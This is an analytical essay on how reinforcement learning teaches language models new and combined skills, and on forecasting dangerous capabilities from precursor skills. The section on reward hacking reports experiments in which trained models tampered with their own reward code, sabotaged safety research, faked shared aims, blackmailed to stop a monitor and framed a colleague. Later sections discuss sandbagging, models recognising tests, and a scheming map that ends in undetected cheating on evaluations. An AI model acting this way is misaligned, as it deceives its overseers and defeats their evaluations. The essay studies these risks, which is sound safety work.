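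Ordinary training can also provide the ability that reinforcement learning builds on. The team kept total computation constant and divided it between midtraining and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Using 20% of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy within that range, while using 80% worked better on the hardest problems. On those problems, combining midtraining with reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone.

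### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

A model that can do two things separately may still have to learn to do one after the other. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes adjacent repeats, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so a model couldn't guess what they did. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned all of them through fine-tuning.

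The researchers then trained copies of this model further on some of the functions and tested them on combinations of the others:

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

After practice on single functions, the model applied one function correctly about 90% of the time. If it could also combine functions perfectly, it would solve about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. It solved fewer than 25%, so combining them was mostly a separate skill it had not yet learned. Practice on pairs taught this skill well enough to raise accuracy on chains of four functions from 1% to 15%.

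Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. On problems with three functions, models without this training usually ignored the combination or misunderstood its structure. The model with this training never ignored the combination, and most of its errors came from applying an individual function incorrectly.

All of these models knew the individual functions, so the comparison doesn't test whether they needed to. Yuan and colleagues came closer to testing this with Countdown, which none of the models practised during reinforcement learning:

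| Basic Countdown skills learned first | Reinforcement learning on strings | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | 35% |
| No | Single functions and pairs | Failed completely |

Practice combining string functions doubled accuracy on a different task, Countdown, but only in a model that already had the basic skills for Countdown. Yuan and colleagues call those skills prerequisites but don't claim they are strictly necessary. A model might also learn them through reinforcement learning on Countdown itself.

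Other experiments also show that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of the string skills and found gains across chains of different lengths. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a transformer on basic rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first got better at the basic steps, then began to merge several of them into a single valid step. But this depended on whether pretraining had organised the basic steps into procedures, so how a model learned the steps mattered as well as whether it knew them.

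How a skill's parts are arranged also affects when models learn it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked models' solutions to Countdown puzzles. The models mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones, such as a + (b × (c − d)), although both examples use three operations on four numbers.

### When both parts are not enough

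Practising skills separately often fails to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning often brought accuracy on individual mathematical skills above 69%, but models rarely solved problems that needed two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks, although training on combined tasks largely improved the separate skills.

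These results fit those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model also needed practice on pairs. The results of *Select and Improve* (2026) are harder to reconcile with theirs. Its models practised chains of three to five mathematical problems during reinforcement learning, but made no progress unless they had already seen examples of two-part chains. The paper acknowledges the discrepancy and concludes that reinforcement learning extended an existing ability to combine skills rather than creating one.

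The starting success rate may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' model began with pairs, some of which it could already solve. A model that starts with chains of three to five parts may almost never succeed, leaving it nothing to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar failure with chains of four string functions, where reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy even after 80 million tokens. Training first on worked examples of combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. The two stages together used half as many tokens as reinforcement learning alone.

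A model can learn two skills well and still be almost unable to use them together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows this without reinforcement learning. The researchers kept each model's weights fixed and taught it skills as "soft prompts", short blocks of learned numbers placed before the input. One block made the model shift digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another made it swap each pair of neighbouring digits, which would then turn 66473782 into 66747328.

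Average accuracy was at most 7.6% in every model tested when the researchers supplied both blocks at once. It was between 88.2% and 100% when they ran the model twice, feeding the first answer back in before applying the second skill. The models could therefore apply each skill separately but had trouble using both in a single pass.

A block trained to work with a particular partner reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3% in two models. Replacing the partner with a different block for the same operation reduced accuracy on the combination to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement scored at least 90% on its own. A skill's own score therefore doesn't show whether another skill can build on it.

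Soft prompts learned separately may conflict more than skills learned together in the model's own weights. But the success with two runs suggests why written reasoning helps. A model that writes down 66473782 before swapping the digits has turned one hard task into two easy ones. The researchers divided the task for the model here, but a model with a habit of setting subgoals may divide it without help, and practice on combined problems can reinforce that habit.

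### When one behaviour brings others with it

Reinforcement learning can also teach unintended behaviour. If training rewards a model for code that passes tests, the model may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some have asked whether learning it leads to other misbehaviour.

In an early study of this question, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious scoring flaws, starting with rewards for flattery. In a small fraction of later tests, the models altered the code that calculated their own reward, which they had not practised.

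MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, found a much broader effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes how models that learned to exploit flawed coding tasks later sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. When a prompt during training described the exploits as acceptable, the models still used them but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

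Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers, and the prompt described both exploits. They then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. In another, it could gain a larger role by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

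| Training | Uses exploits | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits blocked | No | Low |
| Exploits possible | Yes | Higher |
| Exploits possible, and the prompt approves of them | Yes | Low |
| Documents approving of exploits, then exploits possible | Yes | Highest |

The comparison between blocked and possible exploits is good evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers decided which models could learn to cheat. The approving prompt shows that the exploits don't cause wider misbehaviour by themselves, since models with that prompt used the same exploits and earned the same kind of reward.

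Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining text links cheating with other bad conduct, so practice at cheating brings out the rest. They tested the general idea by creating a new link, training the model on about 19,000 artificial documents which stated that models that exploit rewards also prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to exploit the tests, this model justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the exploits had much effect alone. What a model learned earlier can therefore determine which other behaviours appear when it learns a new one.

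Existing links were harder to remove. In the last row of the table, the model first trained on about 56,000 documents that presented exploits as a helpful way to find flaws. It then spoke well of exploits, even when challenged, but after learning to use them it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. On a misbehaviour scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, while those of the other models scored 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association they were meant to weaken.

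The model with the documents also learned to exploit the tests sooner, but extra practice probably doesn't explain its higher score. Once every attempt at a problem succeeds, $A_i$ is zero and learning stops. The model's misbehaviour also stayed level after that point.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In most runs where the prompt described the exploits, the model learned to use them, but wider misbehaviour varied between models and runs, and an approving prompt had no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny's results come from one model and one set of problems, so it isn't clear which features of a model or its training determine how strong the link is.

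### A new ability or a new tendency

A model that starts to blackmail people after reinforcement learning has not necessarily learned how to do so. A large language model can usually write a threatening email before this training, and Jose and Stastny's prompt even explained the exploits. The training may have changed only how often the model does such things. For any behaviour B,

$$P(\text{does B}) = P(\text{tries B}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries B})$$

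Suppose a model tries to frame a colleague in 1% of test situations and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, so it frames the colleague in 0.9% of situations. If training raises the rate of attempts to 40%, the model frames the colleague in 36% of situations, although its success rate per attempt hasn't changed. A test that directly asked for the behaviour would show a 90% success rate before and after training. But a test that only provides an opportunity measures tendency as well as ability, so it can make an old ability look as if it had just appeared.

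The habits that Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama also look more like tendencies than abilities. A small amount of fine-tuning established them, which suggests that Llama could already check its work but seldom did. Even so, Llama learned much more from the same practice once it had these habits, so a change in tendency can help a model gain a new ability.

Repeated attempts help to distinguish a new ability from one the model already had, but only roughly. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts is 1.3%. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 99.9%. The model would then seem to have gained an ability, even though it could already solve the problem on rare occasions.

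Comparing models over many attempts gives stronger evidence that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. On chains of five functions, Yuan and colleagues' trained model led the original by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 with 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, we would expect the gap to shrink as the original model got more attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that, after training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could simplify logical circuits within 16 attempts in ways it had rarely managed in 1,024 before. Any model would eventually find an answer with enough attempts, so no particular number of attempts separates a new ability from a very rare old one.

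Researchers could test the wider misbehaviour more directly by explicitly instructing models trained with and without the approving prompt to carry out the same harmful tasks in a simulation. If both did so equally well, the prompt would have changed the tendency to misbehave but not the ability. Refusals would complicate the comparison, so the researchers might first have to fine-tune both models to comply.

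## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from earlier ones

Developers and governments would like to know that a model is close to a dangerous skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before it gets there. Testing for the dangerous skill itself is often slow and expensive, while simpler skills are cheap enough to test throughout training. An earlier skill, A, could help in three ways. If a model has A, a dangerous skill, B, may be near. If a model lacks A, perhaps it lacks B too. And developers could withhold A to keep the model from learning B. Each use makes its own demands on the link between the two skills:

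| Use of A | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that B is near | A regularly comes before B, early enough for people to act | B comes first, or A appears and B doesn't follow |
| Ruling B out | B does not appear without A, and the test finds A whenever it is there | The model reaches B by another route |
| Preventing B | A helps to cause B, and there is no easy backup route | B appears anyway, perhaps a little later |

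### Warning, ruling out and prevention

An earlier capability can warn of a later one without causing it, as a falling barometer warns of a storm. The two need only a stable association, such as when longer training brings both and one reliably comes first. But the association has to hold for the model in question, and a small change in training can break it. In the reward-hacking experiments, exploits would have been a useful warning of wider misbehaviour, but a misleading one if the training prompt approved of them.

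A model's lack of capability A rules out a later capability B only if B requires A. Copying, for instance, appears long before translation from examples, but the HAPAX model could learn to translate despite copying poorly.

A prerequisite for a dangerous capability can still be a poor warning of it. A model probably has to understand written instructions before it can help with a weapon, so a model that can't understand them is safe in this respect. But nearly every current language model can, so finding this skill in a new one is almost no evidence that it can help with a weapon.

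Even if B never appears without A, a test that sometimes misses A can clear a model that has B. Suppose 20 of 100 models have both A and B, another 20 have only A, and 60 have neither. A test that misses A one time in ten would clear the 60 models that lack A and, on average, 4 that have it. On average, 2 of those 4 would also have B. A cleared model therefore has about a 3% chance of having B, down from 20% before the test, which is useful but does not rule B out.

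Preventing a dangerous capability by withholding an earlier skill requires the strongest dependence between the two, because the model has many thousands of training steps in which it could learn the capability another way. Filtering out text about biological threats prevented the *Deep Ignorance* models from learning the facts in it, but Kimi K3.1 Pro retained most of its gains at exploiting software flaws after Moonshot removed its security training.

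Withholding A to prevent B can also make A unreliable as a warning sign for B. If the model learns B by another route, monitoring for A will not detect B. Developers who use A for both prevention and warning therefore need another way to check for B.

### The proposal to monitor precursory capabilities

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes a warning system based on "precursory capabilities", which it defines as "simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible". These are prerequisites in the sense used here. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to work out how an accident could unfold step by step.

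Pistillo and Stix propose mapping the skills behind each dangerous capability and linking them by cause and effect. For example, a thief who wants to rob a vault needs to be able to open locks, which takes skill with tools, which in turn takes good hand-eye coordination. The researchers would sort the skills into zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

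Pistillo and Stix sketch such a map for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The earliest zones include the model reasoning about itself and about how others can affect it. Later ones include reasoning that it is less likely to reach its goals if others discover them, then hiding its abilities, then hiding them under strong oversight. In the last zone, the model can cheat on evaluations without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix offer the map as an incomplete illustration and don't test its links in a trained model.

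Some links between capabilities hold by definition. A model that can reason about undermining people's oversight can also reason that people affect it, just as a model that does long multiplication by the usual method can add. Other links depend on how a particular model does something. A model might learn to hide its abilities without reasoning about oversight if training rewarded answers that made it look weak. The absence of such reasoning would then be no evidence that the model was safe.

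There is also a trade-off between how early a precursor appears and how informative it is. Good hand-eye coordination is an early sign that someone could become a burglar, but a very weak one, because surgery and tennis require it too. Skill with locks is a stronger sign, but it appears later and leaves less time to respond.

Pistillo and Stix want developers to report each precursory capability as soon as they find it in their own tests, before releasing the model. The reports would go to government AI safety institutes, with tighter security as the capabilities approached a red line. At the time, companies mostly published test results at release or afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the model's system card, which includes its safety tests, nearly three months later.

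### Thresholds in company frameworks

Some company frameworks already included simpler tests in 2024. According to Pistillo and Stix, Anthropic tested its models for steps towards autonomy, including navigating a computer system, exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar lists. But Pistillo and Stix object that most company thresholds are levels of capability, not skills with a known causal link to the danger. A model may well score 40% on a hard test before it scores 80%, but the lower score alone doesn't show what the model still lacks.

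Anthropic's framework has changed a good deal since then. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This rule uses a safety margin to rule out danger, so it works only if the company can tell how far the model is from the thresholds.

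Anthropic originally thought that thresholds set in advance could act as clear triggers, but *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* describes what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity" that undermined this idea. Anthropic replaced the old structure in February 2026. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong overall argument that the risk is low. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on 2 December.

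One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the automation of AI research. It is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is a factor of nine. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or a factor of 81.

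A threshold like this gives little warning unless the company predicts the acceleration, because the evidence that the threshold has been crossed is the acceleration. So far, the policy only suggests that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which is close to what Pistillo and Stix propose.

Under the current policy, the first safety argument about the risk that models might sabotage Anthropic's own work can still rest mainly on what the models can't do. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company lists two limitations of any such argument: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

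Outsiders can't always check whether a company is near a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what it meant. Later in November, Anthropic activated part of its safety framework, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

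Government institutes could do some of this checking. By late 2024, the American institute had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the British one had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Anthropic. Pistillo and Stix argue that such institutes are well suited to receive early warnings because they have technical staff and don't compete with the companies.

### An alarm made from simple tasks

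The implicit curriculum study allows a rough check on how well such alarms might work. Liu and colleagues suggest using their small tasks to monitor whether a model is developing skills ahead of or behind schedule. Their composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", can stand in for the skill we want a warning about, and the component tasks can stand in for its precursors. These tasks are harmless, though, so the alarms' error rates may be very different for dangerous skills.

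In 19 of the 76 cases, the composite task appeared before one of its two components, and in 3 it appeared before both. The result depends on whether the alarm waits for both components:

| The alarm sounds when the model has | Cases in which it sounds too late |
|---|---|
| Both components | 22 of 76 (29%) |
| Either component | 3 of 76 (4%) |

The alarm that needs only one component misses far less, but it gives more false alarms. Of the 38 composite tasks in the study, 12 end by reversing a word. One of them is to make "child" plural and reverse the result, which gives "nerdlihc". Accuracy on these 12 tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. The one-component alarm would sound for the plural task once a model could form plurals, but most models would not go on to learn the full task. An alarm that needs both components would not sound until the model could also reverse words.

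Three misses in 76 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The true miss rate could be as high as 11% even if the cases were independent, and they aren't fully independent because all three misses involve the first-letter component. That component may have been harder than the step it stood for, so a better test might have avoided these misses. But people who choose precursors for a dangerous skill could make the same kind of mistake, and they may not find out until the skill has appeared without warning.

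Some of the 54 cases in the expected order give no useful warning because they are ties. With checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, a 100-day run of a trillion tokens would have one test every two days. If A and B both appear between one test and the next, the model already has B by the time a test detects A.

Testing more often and lowering the alarm threshold both give earlier warning. In the earlier example with plurals and capitals, both components reached 80% at step 3,000, and the combined task reached 80% at step 5,000. An alarm set at 60% would have sounded at step 2,000, giving 3,000 steps of warning instead of 2,000. It would also sound in runs where the components got stuck at 60%.

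### How much the warning varies between runs

Differences between seeds make the lead time less predictable. Suppose A appears at step 4,000 on average and B at step 6,000, and both times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 steps. The average lead time is 2,000 steps. If the two times vary independently, the lead time has a standard deviation of about 1,400 steps, and B appears first in about 8% of runs.

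If the onsets have a correlation of 0.9, so that runs with an early A usually have an early B, the standard deviation of the gap falls to about 450 steps, and B almost never comes first. A can warn of B without causing it, but the warning is more reliable if their timing is linked from run to run. This is another reason to do the seed test described earlier.

### Skills that ordinary tests miss

A test can also miss a skill that a model already has. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. For a while, the models failed when given the ordinary request, even though the researchers could already get them to draw small blue circles by changing their internal activity directly.

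Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Park and colleagues point to language models that did poorly on several BIG-Bench tasks until researchers prompted them to write out their reasoning. They suggest that generative models in general have such hidden capabilities, although their own experiments used small models and simple images.

Poor elicitation can hide the precursor as well as the dangerous skill, and it can make an alarm seem to work when it doesn't. Here is an invented example:

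| Skill | The model has it from | An ordinary test finds it at |
|---|---|---|
| A (precursor) | step 2,000 | step 6,000 |
| B (dangerous) | step 5,000 | step 7,000 |

The model already had B 1,000 steps before the tests detected A, although the test results suggest that A gives 1,000 steps of warning. Better elicitation of A would have allowed a warning 3,000 steps before the model learned B.

Changing internal activity is practical only when researchers know what to change. A more general method is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the skill and see how quickly it learns. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine used this idea in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) and found that some models too small to do a task from a few examples in the prompt could do it after fine-tuning. They could sometimes use such results to predict whether a model trained with up to four times as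 much computation would have the skill without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning has the opposite problem from ordinary tests, because it may teach the model a skill it didn't have. This may not matter for a forecast. If a model can learn a dangerous skill from a few hundred examples, its developers should expect that the next model will soon have that skill, or that someone with access to this model's weights will soon train it to.

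Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that its models do this more often than the company believes. If a model deliberately does badly on a test for A, the result is no longer good evidence about A or B. Pistillo and Stix place this behaviour late in their map of scheming, so the tests would become less reliable as the model approached the red line.

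### Later in the same run, or in the next model

Forecasts are easier within a single training run because the model keeps its size and architecture, and developers know what data is coming. If the earlier capability appears sooner than expected, they can start testing more often, and they can test earlier checkpoints to see how fast it developed. But a planned change in the data or the start of reinforcement learning can still make the dangerous one appear sooner.

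The next model may differ in size, data and training method. Liu and colleagues found that models from different families learned simple tasks in much the same order, which suggests that a precursor in one model may be a precursor in the next. But they tested only models with at most 13 billion parameters, and only during pretraining.

A test of the current model can also come too early to help much in predicting the next one's capabilities. If the current model lacks A, its successor could still acquire both A and B in a single training run. Developers would get a warning only if they tested checkpoints from that run, so a policy of testing only finished models would miss it.

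New training methods are a particular problem for forecasts based on past trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on several measures clearly accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models learn to write out long chains of reasoning, largely through reinforcement learning. The measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so other skills may not have sped up as much. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have underestimated progress in mathematics. Applying the newer mathematics trend to skills that are harder to score might now overestimate their progress.

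*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly a careful forecast can go out of date. Cotra forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. Less than three months after the release of the 5-hour model, its successor had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

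That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and the models were close to solving all of its tasks. In November, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's original median, but the tasks are different, so the new result doesn't show that the January forecast was right.

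### Lead time at the present pace

The faster models improve, the less time a given warning leaves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's measured time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If an alarm sounds at a time horizon of $H_A$ and the danger begins at $H_B$, the warning lasts

$$\text{lead time} = 3.6 \text{ months} \times \log_2 \frac{H_B}{H_A}$$

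If a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 80 hours and the alarm sounds at 20 hours, the warning comes two doublings early. That is 7.2 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, so the same alarm would have given more than a year of warning. Time horizons measure software work, not danger, so this example shows only how the pace of doubling affects lead time.

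Finding out and deciding what to do takes up some of the 7.2 months. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the warning came just after one report and nobody acted until the next, as little as 1.2 months could remain. Anthropic's policy also requires an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier models in two of the areas the policy covers. Testing promptly could preserve much more of the warning time, but only if the company recognises the danger soon enough.

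Measurement error also makes the amount of warning uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the time horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 if all the human times were too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other. At the current pace, time horizons grow by that factor in about 4.3 months, which is more than half of the warning in this example. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time too.

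Models also improve in jumps, because companies release them one at a time. Suppose evaluators had set an alarm at 6 hours and a red line at 12. By METR's central estimates, one Claude model would have been just below the alarm and the next already at the red line. Released models can provide a warning only if the gap between the alarm and the red line is larger than the biggest likely jump between releases. Otherwise, developers have to rely on checkpoints and unreleased models.

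### What to do when an alarm sounds

The best argument for monitoring precursors is that it helps evaluators decide what to test first. Tests for dangerous skills may need experts, special equipment or weeks of work, so it makes sense to start where a simpler test has found a new capability. Finding a precursor can also give developers time to improve security or prepare safeguards before they need them, whereas a test of the dangerous skill can detect it only once the model has it.

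False alarms are tolerable if responding to them takes little time. Suppose only one alarm in five is real. If each alarm leads to two weeks of further testing, evaluators do ten weeks of work for each real danger, which seems reasonable. But if each alarm leads to a two-month pause in training, the company loses ten months for each real danger and will probably start to ignore the alarms. This is a good argument for attaching lighter safeguards to earlier thresholds, as Anthropic suggests, and reserving the most disruptive measures for stronger evidence.

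Reporting precursors also has risks. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that details of a model's capabilities could be dangerous if misused, and that news of one company's progress could push others to go faster. They would therefore limit the reports to government institutes that can keep them confidential.

The main argument against relying on precursors is that a model can be close to dangerous capability B, or already have it, even when tests don't detect precursor A. The tests may have missed A, the model may have reached B by another route, or a new training method may have changed the order in which the capabilities appear. Developers who want to appear safe could even train a model to do badly on the precursor tests without making B any less likely. Evaluators therefore need to test for B directly at regular intervals, whatever the precursor tests show.

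Those direct tests would also show how often the alarms are right. We have very little evidence about this for dangerous skills so far, and it will accumulate slowly because a company may see each skill appear for the first time only once. Researchers could learn more from similarly complex harmless skills. For example, they could choose precursors of the ability to find and fix a difficult software bug, set the alarm's threshold in advance, and measure how much warning it gives over many training runs.
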